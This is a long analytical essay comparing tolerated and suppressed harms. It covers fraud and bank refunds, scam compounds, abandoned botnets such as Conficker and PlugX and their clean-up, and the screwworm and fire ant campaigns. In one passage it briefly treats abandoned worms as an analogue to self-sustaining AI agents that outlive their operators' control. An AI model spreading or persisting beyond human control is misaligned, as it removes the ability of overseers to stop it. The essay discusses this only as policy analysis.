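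Some victims lose far more than the average. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) estimates that about 75,000 frauds in the year to March 2024 cost the victim £10,000 or more. It also cites a survey in which 92 percent of fraud victims had emotional or mental health symptoms.

Reported losses in the United States are larger still. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 288,000 in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026) puts the losses at $20.877 billion, of which $11.366 billion involved cryptocurrency. About 453,000 of the complaints concerned what the FBI calls cyber-enabled fraud, with losses of more than $17.7 billion, or roughly $39,000 per complaint, according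 to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The typical loss is probably smaller, because people who lose a lot are more likely to complain. However, the total excludes losses by people who never contacted the FBI.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that societies tolerate a harm only when its losses are spread thinly, because someone who has lost £10,000 has good reason to demand action. But fraud victims, like families bereaved by road crashes, are mostly strangers to one another, and shame may keep some of them quiet.

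The criminal justice system does little about most frauds. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee once found that fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 900,000 frauds reported each year led to a charge or prosecution, according to The Independent. The Home Office has no such rate for fraud for the year to March 2026, because it left fraud out of its annual figures while the police moved to a new reporting system. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 7.3 percent that year for other crimes with a direct victim.

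Courts sentenced only 3,631 people for fraud in the year to September 2025, and prosecutions have fallen by 56 percent since 2015. Fraud cases take more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 days for the average case. About 82 percent of fraud prosecutions end in conviction, so few people are sentenced mainly because few cases reach court. Police Professional's *Justice response inadequate to meet scale of fraud epidemic* quotes the chair of Parliament's Justice Committee, who complained that work on fraud too often seemed "last in the queue for resources, monitoring and even court time".

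This is partly because the culprit is often hard to find. The ONS found that the victim had no contact with the offender in 79 percent of frauds, and the Home Office says that more than two thirds of cases have an international element. But some victims dealt with a particular seller and still got no help. Lance Bryant, an army veteran, lost £18,000 in a deal over a boat business that apparently did not exist. He told Coast FM's *Why Britain's most common crime has been poorly investigated for decades* that the police had said they couldn't help him. The police said they could not find his report.

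The government says it will invest more than £250 million in its fraud strategy between 2026 and 2029, which is less than 2 percent of the £14.4 billion that it estimates fraud cost in 2023–24 alone. It also wants businesses to pay for new specialist police units, starting with retail, modelled on one that banks already fund. That unit says it saved banks and their customers £273 million in 2025. Fraud looks like a tolerated endemic harm by the markers of payment and response, because victims and companies bear most of the cost and the usual response to a single fraud is a claim to a bank.

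### Making banks pay

Banks in Britain already had to refund many unauthorised payments. Customers who were tricked into approving a transfer had a weaker claim to a refund, because the bank had done what they asked. Many large banks joined a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 its members refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost to such scams. Most firms outside the code refunded far less, about 17 percent overall.

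On 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds to fraud victims compulsory. The rule covers payments that individuals, very small businesses and charities send between British accounts through Faster Payments, the near-instant transfer system. The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers. The victim's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000 a claim, and may deduct up to £100. The bank that received the stolen money then pays half of the refund.

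A bank can refuse to reimburse customers who were not careful enough, unless they were vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers between a person's own accounts unless someone else controlled the receiving one.

Charging the receiving bank was the larger change, because until then those banks had generally paid nothing. Fraudsters need accounts to collect money, and some firms were much worse than others at keeping fraudsters out. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, found that the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the best. Brand owners had also fought spam by targeting the banks that received the money.

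In the rule's first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88 percent of the losses it covers, according to PSR (2026). Frontier Economics estimates that the share refunded rose from 54 percent to 65 percent when scams outside the rule are included. The cap matters little because more than 99 percent of refundable claims fall below it.

Monthly losses were also about 21 percent lower in the year after the rule began than in 2023, according to Frontier, which allowed for a summer peak. That is a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in scams involving smaller sums, such as fake sales.

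Lower losses offset higher refund rates, so banks and other payment firms paid the same total in refunds as before, but they spent more on preventing fraud and handling claims. The table shows Frontier's estimates of the rule's yearly benefits and costs.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses observed so far | +73 |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention, claims and compliance | −44 to −56 |
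| Net benefit | +17 to +29 |
| Further fall, if scams not yet reported declined in the same way | +18 |
| Rise in scams that send money abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit with both assumptions | −4 to +8 |

Frontier thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because losses would probably have risen without the rule as online payments grew and AI tools made deception easier.

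The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Its best evidence that the rule caused the decline comes from differences between firms. The five that had been receiving scam money at the highest rates, and so had the most to lose under the rule, cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent. Some of this difference may be chance, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to look better in the next. But firms also told Frontier that the rule had led them to monitor incoming payments more closely, hold suspicious transfers and hire specialist staff, so the rule probably caused part of the decline. The PSR attributes the whole decline to its policy.

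UK Finance instead reported a 19 percent rise in losses to authorised scams in 2025. The two figures differ mostly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim sends the money. Investment scams can take an average of 18 months to come to light, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 involved scams that began before the rule. Because of this delay, Frontier could not yet tell whether investment scams, which are among the most damaging, had fallen. Its 21 percent figure covers only scams that victims reported within six months.

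### Do refunds make fraud easier to live with?

Refunds could help fraud persist. A victim who gets the money back within a week has less reason to press the police or write to a member of parliament, and the fraudster still keeps the proceeds. UK Finance says of reimbursement that "it is not stopping the fraud". Before Frontier published its review, Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs, which sells services to payment firms, told Payment Expert (2026) that Britain had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system". Banks have an interest in criticising reimbursement because they want other industries to share the cost.

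The timing doesn't suggest that compulsory refunds caused the state's neglect of fraud. Prosecutions had been falling since 2015, nine years before refunds became compulsory. Which? reports that the National Audit Office also found an earlier period in which frauds rose by 12 percent while charges fell by a quarter. Older refunds, for unauthorised payments and under the voluntary code, may have eased the pressure on the state to act. But many victims of authorised scams got little or nothing back at the time, and the police response to them was weak too.

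Frontier found no sign that people took less care because they expected a refund, which is another worry about the policy. Only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims by value because the customer had been careless, though some banks said the standard was hard to apply even when they doubted the customer had taken enough care.

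The rule also changed who has a reason to fight fraud by moving losses, in Olson's terms, from a large, scattered group of victims to a small number of organised companies. Those companies now lobby for tougher measures. UK Finance wants the government to make online marketplaces verify their sellers and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to give social media companies stronger duties to prevent fraud. UK Finance says 66 percent of authorised scams begin online and another 17 percent through calls and texts. In one trial, sharing banks' intelligence with a large platform increased its detection of fraudulent adverts by 30 percent.

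Refunds therefore make fraud easier for victims to bear, and they give banks a reason to prevent it where banks are liable. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the fraud the liability covers. Losses on scam payments abroad, which banks need not refund, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Some fraudsters probably switched to payments abroad because of the refund rule. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but that growth began in early 2023, and cryptocurrency use was also spreading.

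People who lose money by these routes are not guaranteed a refund, yet the state has not launched a special campaign in response. Private mitigation therefore isn't necessary for a society to tolerate a harm, though it may help.

Feasibility explains more, because banks can suppress particular methods of fraud but criminals have so far found others. When banks began to require a second form of identification, criminals persuaded customers to read out their one-time passcodes or took over their phone numbers. The Home Office accepts that "defensive measures rarely stop criminals for long". In 2025, losses from invoice scams and from people posing as company executives, banks or the police fell to record lows, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs.

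### Crackdowns on scam compounds

Many of the networks that run these scams work from call centres or guarded compounds, according to the Home Office. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection systems to banks, say in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminal networks staff compounds with victims of trafficking. The business therefore harms the trafficked workers, who are held in buildings that police could find, as well as the people it cheats out of money.

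A scam compound meets several of the conditions that are supposed to lead societies to suppress a harm. The workers' losses are extremely concentrated, and the site has an address and someone who owns and runs it. By contrast, people whose card details are stolen usually don't know who the thief is or where to find them.

Authorities have acted more forcefully against the compounds than against ordinary fraud, but they have not ended the trade. The Home Office reports that operators in Southeast Asia evade crackdowns by moving their compounds or switching to another country. Similar operations have appeared in South America and Europe, and investigators recently found one with dozens of workers on the Isle of Man. Compounds combine concentrated harm with visible culprits, so the crackdowns can't show which matters more, only that the two together are not enough to stop the business.

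Scam operators can choose where to work, unlike hijackers, who had to pass through an airport. A scam operation needs buildings, an internet connection, workers and officials who will leave it alone, and it can find these in more than one country. Spammers similarly found new hosts after McColo went offline.

The government with the strongest reason to close a compound often has no authority over it. British police can't raid a building in Southeast Asia, and a government that can may lose little from fraud against foreigners. The Home Office lists corruption among the crimes linked to the compounds, so some local officials may profit from them. American authorities had a similar problem with hijackers until the 1973 agreement with Cuba. Closing every refuge for scam operators would require many governments to make agreements and enforce them.

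Crackdowns have so far shown little sign of reducing victims' losses. Americans' reported losses to cryptocurrency fraud rose by 22 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to ASIS International. British losses to investment and romance scams reached a record high in 2025, although many of those scams began earlier. Neither count separates money that went to compounds from other fraud, and losses might have risen faster without the crackdowns.

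Large international operations have recovered some money. In Operation Serengeti 2.0, which INTERPOL coordinated, investigators from Britain and 18 African countries arrested more than 1,200 people over crimes against nearly 88,000 victims and recovered $97.4 million, or about $1,100 per victim. The total recovered is less than half of 1 percent of the losses Americans reported in 2025, though the operation targeted different networks and also covered ransomware.

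If an enforcement operation ends after the arrests, others can take over the business. Britain says it will help INTERPOL set up a global taskforce by 2029 to dismantle compounds through arrests, asset seizures, sanctions, travel restrictions and disrupting their supplies. If governments kept funding that work after compounds became rare, the effort would meet the fourth marker of sustained suppression.

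## Computer worms that outlived their operators

Some harmful software keeps running without its operators. Scam compound operators, by contrast, have to find new premises after police close a compound before they can cheat anyone again. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. A botnet is a group of infected machines that take instructions from whoever controls them, usually to send spam, commit fraud or attack websites. If those people are arrested or lose interest, the machines keep checking for new instructions, and a worm may keep spreading.

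Abandoned worms are the closest existing analogue to self-sustaining AI agents, because nobody controls them. But they run on computers that other people pay for and, unlike the AI-driven worms in some recent experiments, they can't change their methods once their creators have gone.

### Conficker

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft had released an update that blocked it, but about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the update in January 2009. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), an account commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, one security company estimated that infections peaked at 15 million machines. Other researchers thought that was too high, but nearly all agreed that the peak was above 5 million. The worm reached Royal Navy warships and more than 800 hospital computers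 in Sheffield, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*.

Researchers worried most about what Conficker's unknown author might do next. Each day, infected computers checked a new list of 250 web addresses for instructions. The author needed to register only one of those addresses to command the machines. Phillip Porras of the research institute SRI International warned that in the worst case the worm could disrupt "not just countries, but the Internet itself".

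In early 2009, Microsoft, security companies, academics and the firms that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. Its members worked out in advance which addresses the worm would generate each day, and registered or blocked all of them before the author could. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its registration fees. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. With less than three weeks to prepare, the group persuaded nearly all the national registries to help block those too.

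The group made mistakes in March 2009 that let the worm's author update nearly a million machines. In April some of these machines began displaying offers of fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. In 2011 police arrested several people connected with that fraud. When the Rendon Group wrote its account, it knew of no later attempt by the worm's author to use the botnet, and nobody had publicly identified the author.

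Volunteers did most of the work, and some gave up nights and weekends. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although federal money paid for SRI's research on the worm. The experts' fear of escalation led to a large and fairly successful effort, but the government did little.

The effort also had a narrow target. Members of the group thought it had succeeded in keeping the worm's author from using the botnet, and they planned to keep blocking addresses for as long as the threat lasted. But when the Rendon Group asked about removing the worm from people's computers, some called the result an "absolute failure". Conficker was still on at least five million machines. The group had suppressed the author's control over the worm, which was the most likely route to a catastrophe, but people came to tolerate the infections themselves.

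### Six years of clean-up

The addresses that the group registered led to a sinkhole, a server that records each infected machine that contacts it and sends back no harmful instructions. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how quickly 62 countries got rid of Conficker. The worm suited this study because its author had given up on it, whereas changes in the size of most botnets may reflect new moves by the attackers as much as cleanup.

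The records list IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, rather than computers. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep the same one for months. One infected German computer might therefore look like seven over a week. Asghari and colleagues reduced this error by counting the addresses seen in an average hour, then divided that count by the number of broadband subscribers in each country.

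They described each country's infections with a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a constant proportion each week. After the peak, the number of infected machines at time t is

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the height of the peak, t_P is its date and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009. After 52 weeks, e^(−0.009 × 52), or about 63 percent, of the infections remained, which is a fall of 37 percent a year. At that rate the number halves about every year and a half. The slowest countries managed about 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50 percent.

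Conficker's infection peaks clustered around the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after its author's last known use of the botnet. The worm had kept spreading by itself, and Asghari and colleagues think it stopped growing mainly because it ran out of vulnerable machines.

By late 2011, governments and industry groups in Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had set up national programmes to clean up infected computers. These programmes typically collected data on infections and passed it to internet providers, who were supposed to tell their customers. Germany's also offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that countries with such programmes cleaned up faster than the others (p = 0.54). With so few programmes to compare, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre said that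 much of their country's response to Conficker had come before the centre opened in 2010.

Infection was much more clearly associated with national differences in computing. A country's level of technological development and its rate of software piracy together accounted for 78 percent of the variation in peak infections per vulnerable Windows user. With development held constant, peaks in countries with high piracy rates were about 5.5 times as high as those in countries with low rates. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear losing access to the software. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and automatic malware removal, which require no action from the owner, are among the strongest tools available.

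Notifying owners is less reliable. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, while others cleaned their computers and were soon infected again. Both companies nevertheless had fairly low peak infection rates, so warnings may have helped. Finland has had a system for notifying owners since 2005, and its infection rates have also been low for years.

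Some providers may have decided that a worm with no operator didn't justify the expense of contacting customers. But a machine that still has Conficker is also open to newer infections. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 percent of the IP addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in records of Conficker infections. The same-day overlap was 6 percent, which is still high for two infections that each affected only a small share of internet users.

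Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker when the study came out. In many countries the worm was disappearing more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that the owners of the infected machines replaced their computers less often than most people. Asghari told a reporter that these people "might remain infected forever", according to Slashdot's *Cleaning Up Botnets Takes Years, May Never Be Completed*. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes old infections that security specialists still find in industrial and critical-infrastructure systems, where computers can be very hard to update.

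### Deleting PlugX by remote command

The authorities treated PlugX, a spying program, differently. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop one version. The group used PlugX to steal information from governments, businesses and Chinese dissidents.

One self-spreading version of PlugX contacted a single IP address for its instructions, and by 2023 its operators no longer held that address. The Record reported that Sekoia, a French security company, acquired it for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted Sekoia's server each day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. The six-month total probably counts many machines more than once, for the same reason that the Conficker records did. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) wrote that the botnet could be considered "dead", but that anyone who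 took over the address could send commands to the infected machines.

Sekoia could have sent commands itself, but that would have altered other people's computers in many countries without their permission. An article reposted by cur.at says the company instead offered national authorities what they needed to carry out a "sovereign disinfection", in which each state would decide what to do about the machines on its territory.

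After Sekoia reported the botnet, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation. French police had taken control of its infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News, and France shared its removal method with other countries through Europol, according to Security Affairs. The method used PlugX's built-in self-delete command. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not disrupt the computers' normal functions or collect their contents, then used it to remove PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The Justice Department announced the operation in January 2025.

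The FBI needed a court's permission because it was changing privately owned computers without their owners' consent. Federal judges in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. Judges can grant such warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Until December 2016, a judge could generally authorise searches only within one judicial district. An amendment then allowed a single judge to approve remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts, which made it practical to deal with a botnet spread across the country.

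The FBI did not tell owners about the deletion beforehand because it feared that the hackers would change their software, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. It notified owners afterward through their internet providers. A reader commenting on *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025) asked whether the law should expressly permit such operations without the owner's consent. Another contrasted the 4,258 computers with a figure of 45,000 American IP addresses. A single computer's address can change over time, which could explain much of that gap, but some infected machines may also have been switched off or unreachable.

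TechTarget calls such deletions "a common practice" for the FBI, and the Justice Department compares this one to operations against several other Chinese and Russian hacking groups. They are no longer exceptional in the United States, at least when officials can link the infection to a foreign government. But they remain rare relative to the millions of machines in botnets, for practical reasons. Investigators must control the channel that carries commands to the machines, and they need a command that removes the infection safely. A mistake could disable a computer that someone depends on, and Conficker had infected computers attached to hospital equipment. An American warrant also gives the FBI no authority over machines abroad, and deleting the program does not stop a vulnerable computer from being infected again.

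The law had been a larger obstacle when Conficker appeared. Rodney Joffe, who led the working group, complained in a Canadian newspaper in 2009 that a law against running programs on someone's computer without permission had stopped scientists and governments from releasing the equivalent of a vaccine. But changing the law might not have been enough. According to Senki, Conficker seems to have used digitally signed updates, which would have made it hard for anyone but the author to command the machines. PlugX had fewer victims, but its culprit was known and there was a ready-made way to remove it. Those differences probably explain the FBI's action better than the amount of harm does.

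Even so, the American operation was a single round of cleaning that ended when its last warrant expired. To keep PlugX suppressed, the authorities would have to go on looking for new infections after it had become rare.

### Cameras, routers and television boxes

Botnets have since spread from personal computers to household devices. In 2016 a botnet called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders. Its operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send so much traffic to a website or network that it stops working. Three men pleaded guilty in the United States the following year. By then one of them had published the code, and other people kept using it to build new botnets.

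Prosecution can't recall published code. BadBox 2.0 persists in a more ordinary way, because people keep buying devices that already carry it. Criminals put its software on cheap Android television boxes, tablets and projectors before they were sold, so the software doesn't need a worm to reach them. Google put the total at more than 10 million devices when it sued the unnamed operators in July 2025, and said they used the devices for advertising fraud. The operators also sell access to home internet connections, which lets other criminals hide where they are.

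Authorities and companies have tried several times to cut these devices off:

- In December 2024, the German government seized the botnet's control servers and redirected their traffic, according to NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre.
- By March 2025, a further operation had disrupted communication with 500,000 devices. Red Hot Cyber reported that the botnet then began growing again as people bought more of the infected products.
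- After March 2025, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, redirected the traffic of nearly 3 million devices to its own servers.

In January 2026, the FBI and Google were still looking for the people behind the BadBox 2.0 botnet, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Operates the Badbox 2.0 Botnet?* (2026). Google had updated Android's built-in protection to block the harmful apps, but the infected boxes run a version of Android without that protection. Retailers and customs officers could in principle stop such boxes before they reach a home, which nobody can do with a worm. In *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators* (2025), Schneier described the lawsuit as a private company stepping into "a regulatory void left by governments".

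Governments acted more directly against Kimwolf, which had infected more than 2 million devices by January 2026. On 19 March, the United States, Canada and Germany moved against it and three other botnets, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the four had taken over more than 3 million devices and that some of their attacks were large enough to knock almost any target offline. According to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, their operators had launched more than 300,000 attacks. Two months later, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States.

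In March, the authorities seized web addresses, servers and other equipment used to run the attacks. Such seizures can stop an operator from giving orders, but they leave the cameras and routers in people's homes as vulnerable as before. In a similar international operation against three other criminal services in November 2026, police seized 235 servers and recovered 6.4 million stolen login details. Shadowserver (2026) says it is passing on data so that victims and their security staff can deal with the damage.

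Repeated operations of this kind have not driven botnets close to zero. Spamhaus counted 15,226 botnet control servers in the second half of 2023. The number rose to 21,425 in late 2025, then fell 30 percent to 14,952 in the first half of 2026 (Spamhaus, 2026). These figures cover control servers rather than infected devices, but they suggest that botnets are more like a tolerated endemic harm than one that governments are close to ending.

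### Why owners leave infections in place

An infected device usually still does what its owner bought it for. A television box in a botnet still plays films, and a camera used in an attack still shows the front door. CyberScoop reported in 2017 that Conficker, which security researchers were still finding on old systems, did not destroy or steal data. The Justice Department said that owners typically did not know their devices were infected with PlugX, even though it did steal information.

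Owners who do learn of an infection have little to gain by acting. Suppose cleaning a device takes c of its owner's time or money, and prevents harm worth b to the owner and e to everyone else. Cleaning is worthwhile for society if b + e is greater than c, but the owner has a selfish reason to do it only if b alone is greater than c. When a hijacked camera helps knock a stranger's website offline, e may be large while b is close to zero. If a television box was already infected when it was sold, c may be the price of a new box.

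Unlike recipients of spam, who are each harmed a little, the owner of an infected camera may lose nothing. The loss is concentrated on the company whose website goes offline, which gives it good reason to act, but it has no right to enter millions of homes and repair the cameras. Olson's argument would predict that such companies press for action, and SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026) reports that technology firms did help with the March 2026 operation. But their pressure is most likely to lead to action against the people who launch the attacks, since each camera owner contributes so little to any one attack.

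Internet providers are better placed than either group because they can identify the customer behind an infected connection and cut it off until someone cleans the device. But they would have to pay for notices and support calls, and would risk annoying customers whose internet had seemed to work fine. Most of the benefit would go to people on other networks.

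## Screwworm and fire ants: two self-spreading pests, two outcomes

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, wild animals, pets and occasionally people. A rancher who leaves the larvae in a wound will probably lose the animal, whereas the owner of a hijacked camera loses almost nothing by leaving it infected. The red imported fire ant, a South American species that reached Alabama by accident, stings people and livestock and drives out native wildlife. Both pests breed and spread on their own, and neither can be punished for the harm it does.

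In the late 1950s, the United States began large public campaigns against the screwworm and the fire ant. It got rid of the screwworm but came to live with the fire ant. People had nobody to blame for either pest, yet the government fought both, so the lack of a culprit wasn't enough to make people tolerate them. It also can't explain why only one campaign worked.

### What screwworms did to livestock

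A female screwworm lays her eggs at the edge of a wound, which can be as small as a tick bite. The larvae hatch within hours and feed for several days, and the growing wound attracts more females. The larvae then drop to the ground and develop into flies. In warm weather the cycle takes about 21 days.

In 1935, screwworms killed 180,000 livestock in fewer than half of Texas's counties, according to the National Agricultural Library's *The New World Screwworm*. Ranchers constantly checked their animals and smeared wounds with pine tar oil or insecticide. This could save a cow, but the flies kept breeding in deer and other wild animals that nobody treated.

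### How sterile males shrink a population

Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), thought of controlling screwworms by releasing sterile males. A female screwworm mates only once, and if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch, so enough sterile males should make the next generation smaller. By 1936 Knipling's colleague Raymond Bushland could rear the flies in large numbers on ground meat and blood, but neither man could sterilise them in bulk. In 1950 another colleague showed Knipling an article on sterilising flies with radiation, and Bushland found that a hospital X-ray machine could sterilise screwworms.

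Dame, Curtis and colleagues (2009), in *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes*, give an example based on Knipling's calculations. An area has 1,000,000 wild males, and the population would grow fivefold in each generation if left alone. Managers release 9,000,000 sterile males per generation. If there are N wild males and r sterile males for each of them, only one mating in r + 1 produces young, so the number of wild males in the next generation is

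5N / (r + 1)

The table shows this over five generations. The last column shows the result if managers instead used a poison that killed 90 percent of the flies in every generation.

| Generation | Wild males | Sterile males per wild male | Next generation, sterile males | Next generation, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 131,580 | 250,000 |
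| 3 | 131,580 | 68 | 9,535 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 9,535 | 944 | 50 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 | 0 | 31,250 |

The two methods work equally well at first. But the same number of sterile males has a greater effect as wild males become scarce, while the poison only halves the population each time. The initial releases must also be large enough. If the population would otherwise grow fivefold, four sterile males per wild male would hold it steady, and fewer would let it grow.

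Real releases are less effective than this. Factory-reared males are often worse at finding mates, and if they are half as competitive as wild males, managers need twice as many. Females that have already mated elsewhere can also fly in and lay fertile eggs. Dame and colleagues add that the method can work on species whose females mate more than once, provided the sterile males' sperm can compete.

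### From Curaçao to Panama

Flies arriving from the mainland spoiled the first field test, on Sanibel Island in Florida. In 1954 the researchers tried again on Curaçao, 40 miles off Venezuela. They released 400 sterile males per square mile and effectively eradicated the fly there in ten weeks.

Florida's livestock producers, including the Florida Cattlemen's Association, then urged the state to pay for a full campaign. The legislature provided money by 1958, and the federal government matched it. A new plant produced 50 million sterile flies a week. An unusually cold winter had already confined the wild flies to a smaller area, and they disappeared from the Southeast in 1959. When the campaign moved to the Southwest in 1962, ranchers contributed money through their own foundation, treated wounds, and sent larvae to laboratories so managers knew where to drop more sterile flies. The USDA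 declared the country free of native screwworms in 1966.

But flies kept crossing from Mexico. American cases jumped from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. That year the two countries agreed to eradicate the fly in Mexico too. Texas had its last case of the period in 1982, and Mexico had its last outbreak in 1993. The campaign continued south through Central America to the Darien Gap, the stretch of Panama between the canal and Colombia. American officials had judged it the most effective and cheapest place for a permanent barrier, according to the National Agricultural Library's *Extending Eradication*.

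Panama and the United States jointly run the barrier. Pitchstone Waters' *America's Never-Ending Battle Against Flesh-Eating Worms* describes how planes drop sterile flies over the forest and inspectors travel by motorcycle, boat and horse to look for stray infections. When screwworms turned up in the Florida Keys, sterile flies from Panama ended the outbreak within months.

The whole campaign cost more than $750 million, according to *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* (Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias, 2019). The USDA estimates that American livestock producers gain more than $900 million a year from the campaign. Even allowing for inflation, that is a higher return than most public programmes produce.

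Gutierrez and colleagues credit the sterile flies less than the official history does. They estimate the releases were only about 1.7 percent effective on average. In Texas, cold weather and rainfall in the previous year helped predict the number of cases, but the number of sterile flies released did not. They conclude that cold helped eradicate the fly in the north, while in the tropics the releases worked because wild populations there grew slowly anyway. The Texas result is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, because managers used reported cases to decide where to send flies. If they released more flies when outbreaks were worse, a simple comparison would understate the benefit.

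### The campaign against fire ants

Officials first detected imported fire ants near Mobile, Alabama, in 1929. In 1937, the first organised control programme put cyanide dust on mounds across 2,000 acres of one Alabama county. By 1957 the ants had spread to more than 170 counties. Large landowners, cattle producers and insecticide interests pressed Congress to act, and Congress gave the USDA $2.4 million to begin a joint programme with the states.

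The programme's aim was never entirely clear. Sports Illustrated's *The Deadly Spray* (1960) reported that Congress had voted the money for "eradication", but *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972) describes the objective as keeping the ants within the area they already occupied.

Planes and ground crews spread the insecticides heptachlor and dieldrin at two pounds an acre. These stayed lethal to ants for three to five years and were also toxic to many other animals. The USDA cut the dose of heptachlor in 1960, but concern about dead wildlife and contaminated food soon ended that stage of the programme. Rachel Carson criticised it at length in *Silent Spring* (1962), her book on the environmental harm caused by pesticides.

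The government then switched to mirex, a slower poison that ants carried home in bait made of corn grits and soybean oil. Between 1962 and 1978, crews treated 140 million acres with it, counting repeat treatments, according to Drees and Gold (2003), in *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant*. The land covered was 46.6 million acres, each treated about three times on average.

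Mirex also poisoned life in estuaries, and by the late 1960s researchers were finding its residues in the environment and in other species. The Interior Department banned its own use of mirex in 1970–71. In 1977, after a report that mirex might cause cancer, the Environmental Protection Agency cancelled its registrations. Killing the ants also removed a predator of insects that damage crops. The Texas Observer (1976) described a study in Louisiana in which sugarcane borers multiplied after mirex killed most of the ants, and crop losses to the borers reached 69 percent that year.

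Texas continued large-scale treatments with a newer bait into the early 1980s, but by the mid-1980s officials had given up on eradicating the ants from the Southeast. They now advise people to spread bait over their lawns, treat the mounds that still cause trouble, and keep repeating the process. The USDA has also released tiny flies that attack the ants and a disease that weakens their colonies. Imported fire ants now infest more than 367 million acres, according to the University of Tennessee.

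Ants kept returning to land that crews had treated with mirex several times. Drees (2014), in *How to Plan, Implement, and Evaluate a Spot-Eradication Program for Imported Fire Ants*, explains that any untreated colony within miles can supply new invaders, so an eradication programme would have to treat every infested area. Crews did not do that with mirex, so regulators may have withdrawn it before it could eradicate the ants. It is unclear whether treating the whole range at once would have worked, but it would have spread far more of a poison that was already causing damage.

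### The conditions for eradication

Public health has a standard list of conditions for getting rid of an infectious disease, which comes from a 1997 workshop summarised in *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle 1998). Three are biological or technical: an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test for infection, and a germ that needs humans to complete its life cycle. The others concern money and politics. Most of the list also applies to screwworm and fire ants, though neither is a human disease.

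| Condition | Screwworm | Fire ant |
|---|---|---|
| An effective way to stop it spreading | Sterile males, which work better as wild flies become rare | Insecticides killed colonies, but ants returned from untreated land |
| A practical way to find it | Ranchers can see larvae in wounds and send in samples | Mounds are visible, but new queens arrive by wind and on vehicles |
| No refuge beyond the reach of control | Wild animals carry it, but sterile males can find mates there too | Every untreated infested area is a refuge |
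| Proof in a limited area first | Curaçao, four years before the Florida campaign | Arkansas began a 12,000-acre eradication project the same year as the national programme |
| Benefits worth the cost | Yes, by a wide margin on USDA figures | Doubtful, given repeated treatment and harm to other species |
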